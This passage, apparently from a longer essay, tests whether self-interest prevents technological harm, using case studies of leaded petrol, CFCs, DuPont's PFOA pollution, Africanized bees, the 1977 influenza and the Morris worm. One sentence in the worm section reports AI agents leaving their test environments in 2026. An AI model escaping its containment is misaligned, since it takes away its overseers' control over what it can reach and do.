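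Kehoe's mistake was to treat the lead he found in everyone as normal. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered this while trying to date the Earth. He needed to measure tiny amounts of lead in meteorites, but lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept contaminating the samples. In 1965 he reported that the northern atmosphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe reviewed the paper and recommended publication so that its conclusions could be "faced and demolished". Patterson lost research funding, and oil executives on a board at his institute pressed his dean to dismiss him. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* gives an estimated pre-industrial blood level of 0.016 micrograms per decilitre, so Kehoe's adult threshold was about 5,000 times the natural level.

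The knowledge condition is hard to judge here. The makers knew that lead could kill, but they could tell themselves that traces of it in the street were harmless. They then paid for nearly all the research that might have shown otherwise. In the incentive argument, a builder either knows of a danger or doesn't, but these builders had a financial reason not to find out.

The cost and timing conditions failed. No parent could have traced a child's lower test scores to a particular company's petrol. Patterson's paper came 42 years after sales began, and by then GM and Standard Oil had sold their shares in Ethyl. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, a bill due in 42 years counts for about a seventeenth of its size.

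### The harm from leaded petrol

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) made the most detailed estimate of IQ lost to lead in the United States, in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. For the years since 1976, they used a national health survey with blood tests from 11,616 young children. No such tests exist for earlier years, so they estimated blood lead back to 1940 from sales of leaded petrol, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. They then converted blood lead into lost IQ, using pooled studies of children in several countries, and added up the losses for everyone alive in 2015.

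More than 170 million Americans, over half the population, had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre in early childhood. The population as a whole lost about 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost an average of 5.9.

The figures before 1976 are projections, and the total includes lead from paint and pipes, although petrol was the largest source. Even with a generous margin for error, the loss is enormous. It also occurred at blood lead levels that Kehoe had called safe. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites a study that found that IQ drops by 7.4 points as blood lead rises from 0 to 10 micrograms, and by only another 2.5 between 10 and 30.

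Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) in *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). UNEP cites an estimate that the worldwide ban prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

### CFCs, a safety improvement

Refrigerators of the 1920s used ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide. All three are toxic, some can burn, and leaks killed people in their homes. GM, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked Midgley for a safer refrigerant. In 1928 he and his colleagues settled on dichlorodifluoromethane, a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that GM and DuPont sold as Freon. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society by breathing in a lungful and blowing out a candle, to show that it was neither very poisonous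 nor flammable.

This time the demonstration was honest, because CFCs were safer for anyone near a refrigerator, and they must have saved many lives. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans, air conditioners and foam. As late as 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock, who had detected traces of them all over the world, wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard".

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what eventually happened to all this gas. Their answer, published in *Nature*, ran as follows:

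1. High in the atmosphere, ultraviolet light splits oxygen molecules (O₂) into single atoms. Each atom can join another O₂ to make ozone (O₃), which absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that damages skin, eyes and crops.
2. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower air breaks them down, and rain does not wash them out. Over several years they drift up to the ozone layer.
3. There the ultraviolet light is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom (Cl) off the molecule.
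4. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
5. A free oxygen atom then releases the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The last two reactions together turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can react again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound. CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they were so stable, and that stability also allowed them to reach the ozone layer.

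### From the prediction to the Montreal Protocol

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, called the theory that they destroy ozone unproven. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs endangered health. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. Around 1980 DuPont cut back its research on substitutes, which would have cost more than CFCs and had no market without a law restricting CFCs.

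The industry's doubts had some basis. Between 1979 and 1984 the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from roughly 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. Then in 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that about a third of the ozone above their station vanished each spring. Scientists count an area as part of the "hole" when its ozone falls below 220 Dobson units (Kovac 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*), equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 2.2 millimetres thick at ground-level pressure.

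No model had predicted the ozone hole, because the models left out reactions on ice clouds. These thin clouds form in the ozone layer during the dark polar winter, and on their surfaces chlorine compounds that are otherwise harmless to ozone react and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone so fast that levels collapse within weeks.

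Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont had supported international limits since 1986, partly because rules in the United States alone would have helped its foreign competitors. Western steamboat owners may have wanted licensed engineers for the same reason. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel confirmed that ozone was thinning well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. This kept the promise it had made in 1975, but after thirteen more years of emissions. Later amendments ended production in rich countries by 1996 and elsewhere by 2010.

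In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA modelled a world without the treaty. With CFC production growing by 3 per cent a year, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065 in their model, and midsummer sun in a city like Washington burned skin in about five minutes. This is best read as an upper limit, since they assumed that nobody would react for decades while the damage mounted.

### How well correction worked

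*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a scientific review, treats CFCs as the same error as leaded petrol: people adopted a promising technology without considering its consequences. The comparison is a little unfair to the makers of CFCs, who tested their product for the dangers they knew about and found none. More toxicity tests would not have helped, because the danger lay in chemistry that nobody had worked out. Howe's confidence in the manufacturers' self-interest had at least some logic in the case of leaded petrol, since they had been warned. The makers of CFCs had no such warning for 46 years, so even a company that put safety before profit would have sold them.

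A defender of the moderate version can reply that people corrected both mistakes in the end. The dates are less comforting for lead than for CFCs:

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First sold | 1923 | about 1930 |
| First warning of the harm to the public | 1922 | 1974 |
| US ban (sale for road vehicles; production) | 1996 | 1996 |
| End of legal sale or production worldwide | 2021 | 2010 |
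| Time from warning to worldwide end | 99 years | 36 years |

The makers did not lead the correction in either case. Patterson and the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman, who showed that children with more lead in their teeth did worse at school, worked outside the industry. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on lead in 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* recounts that the EPA official who drafted them had trouble finding scientists who would support them in public. Ethyl sued and won in 1974, then lost in 1976, when a full appeals court ruled that the law did not require proof of actual harm.

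Carmakers also gained a commercial reason to abandon lead that had little to do with poisoning. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner exhausts, and carmakers met the requirement with catalytic converters. Lead ruins the platinum in these converters, so GM, which had brought leaded petrol to market, now needed unleaded petrol to sell its cars. Self-interest helped to end the harm, but only after a law had changed what was profitable.

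Blood lead in young American children fell from an average of 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996, which shows how well the rules worked. The rules came too late for people who had already grown up, because lead permanently damages a developing brain. Lead from old exhaust also remains in city soil.

The ozone layer can repair itself, since sunlight keeps making ozone, but some CFCs last about a century in the air. The World Meteorological Organization expects full recovery within decades and ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992 (王, *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributes its size to the weather and considers the long-term recovery on track. Hydrofluorocarbons, which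 replaced CFCs, don't damage the ozone layer, but some trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, and a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol now limits them.

The correction also depended on luck. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Paul Crutzen, who shared the chemistry prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had based its refrigerants on bromine, he argued, an ozone hole would have opened worldwide and in every season during the 1970s, probably before anyone understood the chemistry. Midgley's team chose chlorine and fluorine because they made a good refrigerant, without knowing that the choice would affect the ozone layer.

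## DuPont and PFOA, 1951 to 2017: a calculation in which pollution paid

DuPont, which made both tetraethyl lead and CFCs, also contaminated the drinking water of about 70,000 people on the border of West Virginia and Ohio with PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon. Lawsuits later forced the company to hand over thousands of internal documents, including a memo on a 1984 meeting about whether to stop. Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales, in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026), use these documents to estimate what each choice was worth to DuPont at the time. They conclude that polluting was probably the most profitable choice, although preventing most of the harm would have cost only about $1 million a year.

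### What PFOA did and what DuPont knew

A DuPont scientist discovered Teflon by accident in the 1930s while experimenting with refrigerants. Making it in bulk was dangerous until the company learned that PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid) stabilized the reaction. PFOA is a surfactant, a substance that lowers the tension between two surfaces, as soap does. The strong bonds between its carbon and fluorine atoms make it withstand heat and repel water. They also keep it from breaking down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. It is one of the PFAS, or "forever chemicals".

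DuPont began buying PFOA from 3M in 1951 and used it at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the Ohio River, the air and unmarked landfills.

DuPont's scientists learned of the danger in stages:

- By the early 1960s the chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits.
- In 1978 a company doctor noted raised liver enzymes in workers' blood.
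- In 1979 the company's laboratory reported that PFOA damaged rats' eyes and killed dogs. By then DuPont also knew that it accumulated in the body.
- In 1981 3M reported eye defects in the offspring of exposed rats. DuPont monitored seven pregnant workers, and two of their babies had defects of the eyes and nostrils. Seven births are too few to prove a cause, but the company's own guidelines treated a rate of one in five as alarming. It moved women out of the unit and did not tell the authorities or the neighbours.
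- In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from their homes and from public fountains, and the samples contained PFOA.

DuPont did not know how much harm small doses of PFOA did. It learned only in 1988 that the chemical caused cancer in animals. In 2012, an independent panel linked PFOA to six human diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

### The meeting of May 1984

The heads of nine business units met at headquarters in Wilmington, Delaware, with the chief toxicologist and legal and scientific staff. They had three options:

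1. Stop using PFOA.
2. Keep using it, and pay for abatement (equipment to reduce the emissions).
3. Keep using it without abatement.

The executives knew that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they worried about losing a very profitable business. DuPont chose the third option and more than doubled production.

The memo contains the costs as managers saw them. Replacing PFOA would put $100 million to $200 million of profit a year at risk. An incinerator to destroy the emissions would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales convert these sums, and the later harm and penalties, into their value in 1984:

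| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from using PFOA until 2013 | about $1.1 billion |
| Harm to the health of people near the plant | $369 million |
| Fines and settlements, 1997 to 2017 | about $100 million |
| Cost of abatement | $18.8 million |

The cost of abatement is easy to reconstruct. In 1984, short-term government debt paid 9.8 per cent and people expected inflation of 4.2 per cent, so the real interest rate was 5.6 per cent. At that rate, $1 million a year forever is worth $1 million / 0.056, or about $17.9 million. Adding the $1 million for construction gives about $18.9 million, which is roughly their figure.

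To measure the harm to health, they estimated the extra cases of the six diseases among the 70,000 residents, including 21 more kidney cancers a year. They then added up the cost of treatment and $3.6 million for each life lost. They left out damage to the environment, harm to people elsewhere and the suffering of patients who survived. They may have overestimated the kidney cancers, because they doubled the risk for all 70,000 residents even though some had less exposure than others. But their estimate of the total harm would have to be about twenty times too high before abatement stopped being worthwhile for society.

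DuPont did not have to pay for that harm in 1984, only for whatever penalties might follow. If *p* is the chance of being caught and punished, and abatement would have prevented the whole bill, then polluting without abatement paid when

$18.8 million > *p* × $100 million

that is, when *p* was below about 19 per cent. This is the general rule for when release pays, with the saved cost of abatement as the gain.

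On the same figures, the threat of liability might have persuaded DuPont to build the incinerator, but not to stop using PFOA. Even if executives had been certain of punishment, it made no financial sense to give up $1.1 billion of profit to avoid a $100 million bill. Aligning managers' interests with shareholders' would not have helped either. Most directors were in a bonus scheme tied to earnings, and executives held about 1.5 million stock options, so they shared the company's interest in polluting.

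DuPont was unlucky. It saved $19 million in abatement costs but incurred $100 million in penalties. Pollution paid in the sense that its expected profit was positive, even though DuPont ended up losing money.

### What the delay was worth

Shapira and Zingales summarise the effect of delay by equating a $1 billion sanction in 2017 with $100 million in 1984. The discount rate this implies follows from the 33 years between the two dates:

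(1 + *r*)^33 = 10, so *r* = 10^(1/33) − 1 ≈ 7.2 per cent

The paper's own calculation, however, uses a discount rate of 9.8 per cent. At that rate, $1 billion paid in 2017 was worth about $46 million in 1984. The calculation still reaches $100 million because DuPont paid some of the penalties earlier. In 2005 it settled a class action over drinking water for $107 million, plus a health study and medical monitoring worth about $350 million. That year it also paid the EPA $16.5 million for failing to disclose what it knew. In 2017 it paid about $670 million to settle some 3,500 personal lawsuits. Discounted to 1984, the 2005 sums come to about $66 million and the 2017 settlement to $31 million, although the 2017 settlement was larger.

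If the same penalties had arrived ten years earlier, their present value in 1984 would have been $255 million, and polluting would have been profitable only if the chance of punishment was below 7.4 per cent. If they had arrived twenty years earlier, the threshold would have been 2.5 per cent, by the paper's estimate. A court would have to more than double the penalties to have the same effect as imposing them ten years earlier.

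The threshold also depends on the interest rate. The article's appendix gives a rate of 13.5 per cent for ten-year government debt, which arguably suits penalties so far in the future better. At that rate the penalties shrink to about $43 million and the cost of abatement to about $12 million, which raises the threshold to 27 per cent. The rate the article uses therefore makes its case look weaker, if anything.

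### Why litigation, regulation and reputation all failed

Lawsuits, regulators and public opinion can all discourage pollution, but they only make up for each other's weaknesses if they fail for different reasons. If an industry has too much influence over its regulator, for example, victims can still sue. In the case of PFOA, all three depended on information that DuPont controlled, so they could all fail for the same reason.

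People do not sue over a chemical they have never heard of. A company lawyer held workshops on what employees should not write down about PFOA. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study its effects, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Like the makers of leaded petrol, they had a financial reason not to find out. The first people to sue were the Tennants, a farming family whose cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. Their lawyer, Robert Bilott, found a passing mention of PFOA in the company's files. Even after the first disclosures, it took about 16 years to reach the largest settlement.

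Regulators knew almost nothing either. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped to shape, presumed that chemicals already in use were safe. The EPA could demand tests of them only if it had evidence of a substantial risk, and the companies held that evidence for PFOA. They had a duty to report it, but they could persuade themselves that a risk was not yet substantial. DuPont also used several names for PFOA in its reports, which made them harder to connect. When it found PFOA near the plant at levels above its own guideline of 1 part per billion, it adopted a guideline of 150 parts per billion. The West Virginia official who signed the first agreement with DuPont later joined the consultancy that DuPont hired to carry it out.

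Reputation was no better a safeguard. DuPont was the area's largest employer and main advertiser, local journalists avoided the story, and people at the Tennants' church shunned them. National newspapers began covering the story in 2003, once the lawsuits had produced documents they could safely quote. By then, 19 of the 29 people who had been directors in 1984 had died or retired, and Shapira and Zingales found no press coverage that blamed the other ten. One director, Richard Heckert, became chief executive in 1986, and his Wall Street Journal obituary praised him as an environmental visionary who had ended DuPont's production of CFCs. Other research suggests that companies lose business when they cheat their customers or investors, but much less when they harm strangers.

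### How far to trust the 19 per cent

Nobody knows what chance of punishment the executives had in mind, or whether they thought about it in these terms at all. Shapira and Zingales argue that it must have been below 19 per cent because DuPont's eventual punishment depended on four unlikely events:

- The Tennants got a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, through a family connection. His firm paid him a salary while he fought the case for almost twenty years.
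- DuPont's staff, including a company lawyer, wrote candid emails without realising that the other side could obtain them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a dangerous substance to claim the cost of medical monitoring without proving that they were already ill.
- Bilott's team spent $70 million of the class-action settlement on research, paying residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview. About 65,000 took part, and the results established the link to disease.

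If each event had an even chance and they were independent, all four would occur together about 6 per cent of the time. This particular route to punishment was therefore unlikely, but there could have been others. North Carolina DEQ's *Attorney General Jackson, DEQ Secretary Wilson announce nearly $600M deal with DuPont/Chemours* (2026) describes one in which researchers found PFAS in the river below another former DuPont plant and published their results in 2016, and the state went to court the next year. That was 32 years after the meeting, so any resulting bill would still have carried little weight in DuPont's calculation.

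Better evidence comes from 1991, when the EPA offered companies reduced penalties for reporting risks late. The agency received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. An executive in 1984 could reasonably have believed that companies that kept quiet usually went unpunished.

It is also uncertain what the executives expected to pay. Company staff called PFOA their "number one legal issue", but the article dates this remark to the 1980s in one place and the early 1990s in another, so it may not reflect what people thought in 1984. The memo on the meeting records a "consensus" that long-term exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard. Shapira and Zingales point out that the memo left out important findings, and they argue that ignorance of the risk does not adequately explain the decision. They may be right about the company, whose scientists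 knew a great deal, but some of the nine business heads may have believed the reassurance. If so, the knowledge condition failed for the people who made the decision, and they may never have weighed the penalties.

The calculation also assumes that abatement would have prevented every later penalty. DuPont had been polluting since 1951, so it would probably have owed something anyway. If abatement had avoided only half of the bill, polluting would have paid at any chance of punishment below 38 per cent. However, the 19 per cent figure leaves out damage to the company's reputation, and a loss of trade worth $100 million in 1984 would halve that figure.

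The authors chose DuPont as a "least likely" case, meaning one where standard theories predict that deterrence will work. It was an old company with a reputation to protect and plenty of money to control its pollution. Unlike many steamboat owners, it could also afford to pay for the harm, so the risk of bankruptcy cannot explain its decision. If deterrence failed at DuPont, it could presumably fail at less careful firms. But one case cannot show how often that happens, and a company that bought an incinerator without any dispute would not have left a similar record.

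### What DuPont and its successors have paid since

The tally of penalties ends in 2017, the year in which Shapira and Zingales released the first version of their study. DuPont had by then moved the business that used PFOA into a new company, Chemours, and it later split off another, Corteva. In 2021 the companies agreed to share up to $4 billion of the cost of PFAS pollution from before July 2015, with Chemours bearing half. Chemours' *Note 22. Commitments and Contingent Liabilities* shows about $1.3 billion of this still available at the end of 2025, so they had used up roughly $2.7 billion. The main settlements since 2021 include:

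- $1.185 billion for public water systems across the United States, according to ASDWA's *Judge Approves Settlement Requiring DuPont, Chemours, and Corteva to Pay $1.1 Billion* (2024). This leaves out claims for personal injury.
- $875 million for New Jersey. DuPont (2025) put the present value at about $500 million, because the companies will pay over 25 years.
- About $450 million in penalties and clean-up work by Chemours, under a federal settlement that includes the West Virginia plant. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. says chemical maker Chemours to pay $450M to settle 'forever chemicals'* (2026) notes that it does not resolve DuPont's own liability. When the government announced it in June 2026, it still needed a court's approval.
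- $455 million for North Carolina and 11 local governments, mostly over other PFAS, including GenX, the chemical that replaced PFOA. Claims Journal's *Chemours, DuPont, Corteva Settle North Carolina 'Forever Chemicals' Claims for $455M* (2026) reports that the payments will run for 15 years.

If the companies spend the full $4 billion, and all of it is treated as due in 2024, its value in 1984 was about $95 million, discounted at 9.8 per cent a year. That roughly doubles DuPont's bill and lowers the threshold from 19 to about 10 per cent. The calculation probably overstates the change, since much of the money is for other chemicals and other plants, which an incinerator in West Virginia would not have affected. Still, it is harder to be confident that the executives put the chance of punishment below 10 per cent than below 19.

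## Bees, influenza and the Morris worm, 1957 to 1988: accidents that spread by themselves

African honeybees got loose in Brazil in 1957, an old influenza virus returned in 1977 and the Morris worm overloaded the Internet in 1988, all by accident. DuPont's executives had a billion dollars of profit to protect when they decided to keep polluting, but nobody had a comparable reason to cause any of these events. In each case, what escaped could multiply, so the harm did not depend on how much anyone produced or sold.

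### The honeybees

European honeybees had lived in Brazil for more than a century without spreading far from where settlers kept them. The government wanted a bee that would make more honey in the tropics and asked the geneticist Warwick Kerr to breed one. In 1956 Kerr brought 36 African queens to a research station in São Paulo state, where he and his colleagues crossed them with European drones, according to *Engaging indigenous and academic knowledge on bees in the Amazon*.

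As a precaution, they fitted the hives with queen excluders, grids that worker bees can pass through but the larger queen cannot. A swarm that leaves to nest elsewhere takes a queen with it, so the grids kept the African stock in place. In October 1957 a local beekeeper noticed the excluders and, presumably not knowing why they mattered, took them off, and 26 queens left with small swarms.

The escaped bees mated with the European bees around them, and the hybrids thrived. According to *Reexamination of honey bee Africanization in Mexico and other regions*, they reached Mexico, about 6,400 kilometres away, in 1986 and now live from northern Argentina to the central United States. *Clinical complications in envenoming by Apis honeybee stings* reports that the hybrids sting four to ten times as often as European bees, often in groups, and pursue threats for longer.

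Nobody could recall the bees. Mexico set up a control programme before they arrived and still runs it almost 40 years later, but *Dominance of African racial ancestry in honey bee colonies of Mexico* found that African ancestry prevails, especially in the tropical regions. South American beekeepers adapted by moving their hives to remote places. Mexican honey production fell in the 1980s but has partly recovered.

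The hybrids also had advantages. In the American tropics they survive better and make more honey than European bees, according to *Managed European-Derived Honey Bee, Apis mellifera sspp, Colonies Reduce African-Matriline Honey Bee*. They also tolerate the parasitic mite *Varroa* so well that their keepers generally do not treat them for it. Brazil got the bee it wanted, but the bee's hardiness also helped it spread into countries that had not chosen to import it.

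### The influenza of 1977

In May 1977, scientists in north-east China isolated an H1N1 influenza virus, a type that had disappeared from humans twenty years earlier. By early 1978 it had reached Britain and the United States, where 76 per cent of the cadets at the Air Force Academy fell ill within nine days. It mostly affected people aged 26 or younger, because older people had been exposed to H1N1 before and were still immune. The illness was mild. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, cite a death rate below 5 per 100,000 people, slightly lower than in an ordinary influenza season.

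Influenza viruses mutate as they pass from person to person, so this strain should have changed a great deal if it had circulated unnoticed since 1950. Rozo and Gronvall compared one of its surface proteins with the same protein in strains from 1948 to 1951 and found differences at only four of 566 positions.

The natural explanations are weak. Kilbourne (2006), in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, notes that nobody has found influenza lying dormant in the body and asks which animal could have carried it unchanged for two decades. He calls the possibility that the virus had instead been in a freezer "a disturbing thought" because it implied secret experiments with live virus.

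If the 1977 virus did come from a freezer, it most likely escaped through a vaccine trial. A live vaccine contains a virus that scientists have weakened so that it produces immunity without serious illness, but if the weakening is incomplete, the virus can spread. Scientists had a reason to work on H1N1 at the time, because in 1976 a related virus from pigs had infected 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, killing one, and the US government had announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Soviet scientists had tested live influenza vaccines on almost 40,000 children, and a plant in Odessa was making a live H1N1 vaccine in 1977. Many of the 1977 samples also had a trait typical of weakened strains. The Chinese virologist C. M. Chu told a colleague that the outbreak came from trials involving several thousand military recruits. Rozo and Gronvall favour the vaccine-trial explanation, but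 Chu's remark is hearsay and they cite no record of the trial.

Others blame a laboratory accident, and Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, treat an accidental release as established. The World Health Organization (WHO) ruled out an accident at the time because Soviet and Chinese laboratories said they had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for years. Their statements are poor evidence, since a laboratory that had started a pandemic might well deny it. Rozo and Gronvall make the better objection that nearly identical viruses appeared in three parts of China almost at once, which does not look like a single accident. But *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* puts the release about a year before anyone detected the virus, which would have given it time to spread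 from one source.

Deliberate release is possible but unlikely. The Soviet Union had a huge biological weapons programme, but experts do not think it seriously pursued influenza.

*The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* argues that the virus need not have come from a laboratory. It argues that one of the genes resembles that of a 1947 strain, so the virus was a mixture that could have formed naturally. However, a gene from 1947 should also have mutated by 1977. The paper also argues that a laboratory at fault would have admitted it by now, but such admissions can't be counted on. After anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government took 13 years to admit the truth.

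The evidence that the 1977 virus came from a frozen stock is therefore strong, but the evidence for any particular route of escape is much weaker. Whether the cause was a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident matters little to the incentive argument, because nobody stood to gain from an epidemic in either case. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* recounts that experts at a WHO meeting in April 1976 had already urged extreme caution over live vaccines made from the Fort Dix virus, in case they spread.

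Once the virus was passing between people, nobody could withdraw it, and H1N1 was still circulating in 2005. That year a supplier accidentally sent another type that had died out, H2N2, to laboratories in 18 countries, in kits for checking the accuracy of their tests. Health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples, and no outbreak followed. The recall could work because the virus was still in vials and the authorities could find out who had them.

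### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell University when he wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The Internet then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly for research. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on the appeal of his conviction, he wanted to show how weak the network's security was. Cornell's investigating panel was less sure of his motive, and suggested that the worm was perhaps just "the unfocused intellectual meandering of a hacker" (quoted in Meredith, 1989, *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*).

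Morris wanted the worm to go unnoticed, so it had to use little of each computer's time. Before copying itself onto a machine, it checked whether a copy was already there. Morris worried that administrators would keep the worm out by making their machines falsely answer yes, so he programmed it to ignore every seventh yes and copy itself anyway. He expected people to switch their machines off every week or two, which would clear any extra copies. But he underestimated how often copies of the worm would check the same machine, and the extra copies piled up within hours.

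Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* and Spafford's *The Internet Worm* (1989) analyze the program itself and describe the rule slightly differently. When two copies met on a machine, one of them was supposed to quit, but one copy in seven skipped this step and became "immortal". Copies that were due to quit also kept working for a while first. New copies did not receive the list of machines already infected, so they kept trying to infect the machine they had come from.

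Morris released the worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. It reached the main computer science machine at the University of Utah at 8.49 p.m. Pacific time, according to local records, and 77 minutes later the machine was unusable. An administrator killed the copies, but about twenty minutes later the load was higher than before, and he shut the machine down.

When Morris realised what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, who sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm. It arrived almost two days late because administrators fighting the worm had shut down a computer on its route. Programmers at Berkeley worked out a first set of fixes without it and published them in less than twelve hours. Most sites had removed the worm after two days.

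Nobody knows how many machines the Morris worm infected. GAO's *Security* (1989), a report by the investigative office of the US Congress, found no official count. The usual figure of 6,000 reportedly came from an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which someone then applied to the whole Internet. Other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines, and a Harvard researcher who questioned users put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. The FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018) still gives 6,000.

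The cost is even less certain. The Harvard researcher estimated it at between $100,000 and $10 million, mostly for staff time and lost computing time. Two government laboratories alone put their losses at $172,500, so the bottom of that range must be too low. *WORM Commision Finds Morris Responsible* (Geymont, 1989) reports that Cornell's inquiry dismissed an estimate of $96 million as grossly exaggerated. The worm destroyed no files, though experts told GAO that a few changes to the program would have let it do so.

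### How a small error becomes a large one

If a gallon of leaded petrol does twice as much harm as its maker expected, the total harm also doubles. But an error about how fast something copies itself compounds with each round of copying.

In a simplified model of the worm, each copy tries to enter already infected machines *a* times an hour, and one attempt in seven succeeds. The number of copies then grows by a factor of 1 + *a*/7 every hour, and by a factor of (1 + *a*/7)^*t* after *t* hours.

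| Attempts per copy per hour | Growth per hour | Copies after 12 hours, starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 5 |
| 2 | 29% | 20 |
| 4 | 57% | 227 |

If a programmer expects one attempt an hour and there are two, there will be four times as many copies as planned by the next morning. With four attempts an hour, there will be about 45 times as many. The table is only an illustration, because real machines seized up before the numbers could grow like this for long. But it shows why a rule that blocks six attempts in seven can look strict and still fail to limit the number of copies.

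With a virus, a small error can also decide whether there is an epidemic. Suppose a weakened vaccine strain starts with 100 people. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, only about 12 people catch it in the twentieth round of infection, and the outbreak is dying out. If each infects 1.1 others, the twentieth round has about 673 cases and the next will have more. A trial with a few dozen volunteers could easily fail to distinguish the two strains.

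Compounding also leaves less time for correction, and the moderate version of the incentive argument depends on correction. The worm was the easiest of the three to correct, because every copy was on a machine that somebody could switch off and repair. Even so, some sites had not reconnected to the Internet three weeks later.

### Whether better incentives would have prevented them

The incentive argument applies to the choices people make. Kerr chose to import African bees and Morris chose to release a worm, but the harm came from mistakes, and both men had taken precautions to prevent it.

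One can reply that incentives affect how many mistakes happen, because people check their work more thoroughly when a mistake would do them serious harm. The worm gives this some support. GAO heard that the people who managed research computers often did so part-time, alongside their own research, and were not very concerned with security. Some sites let users move between machines without a password because it was convenient. More than a month after the worm, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied repairs for the flaws it had used. Lax security at one site helped the worm reach others, so those who skipped precautions suffered only part of the resulting harm.

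But this reply helps the incentive argument only if careless people pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a precaution costs $10,000 and cuts the chance of an escape from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and an escape would do $10 million of damage. The precaution prevents $100,000 of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But someone who could be made to pay only $50,000 would save just $500 on average by buying it, so they probably won't. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, about a tenth of even the lowest estimate of the damage. So the reply leads to the conditional version of the argument, in which the law has to make people pay for the harm they cause.

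Stronger incentives would also have failed to prevent some of these mistakes. Morris already had a good reason to get the rate right, since he wanted the worm to stay hidden. He still got it wrong, even though officials told Spafford that he had tested early versions on Cornell's computers. A larger penalty might have led Kerr to lock up the hives, but only if he had thought of a stranger removing the grids. Money and expertise do not guarantee containment either, as AI developers found when agents left their test environments in 2026.

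Care does make escapes rarer. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, 56 of which infected people in the community. That is not many for so long a period of work with dangerous microbes, although laboratories have surely concealed others. But the risks add up across sites, however careful each one is. If 500 sites each have a 1 per cent chance of an escape every year, there will be five escapes a year on average. If the sites become ten times safer, there will still be one every two years. That rate would have been excellent for steamboat boilers, whose explosions were over in seconds, but a single escape can be enough to establish a virus or a swarm of bees across a continent.

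## Banks and trading firms, 1998 to 2012: self-interest as a safeguard

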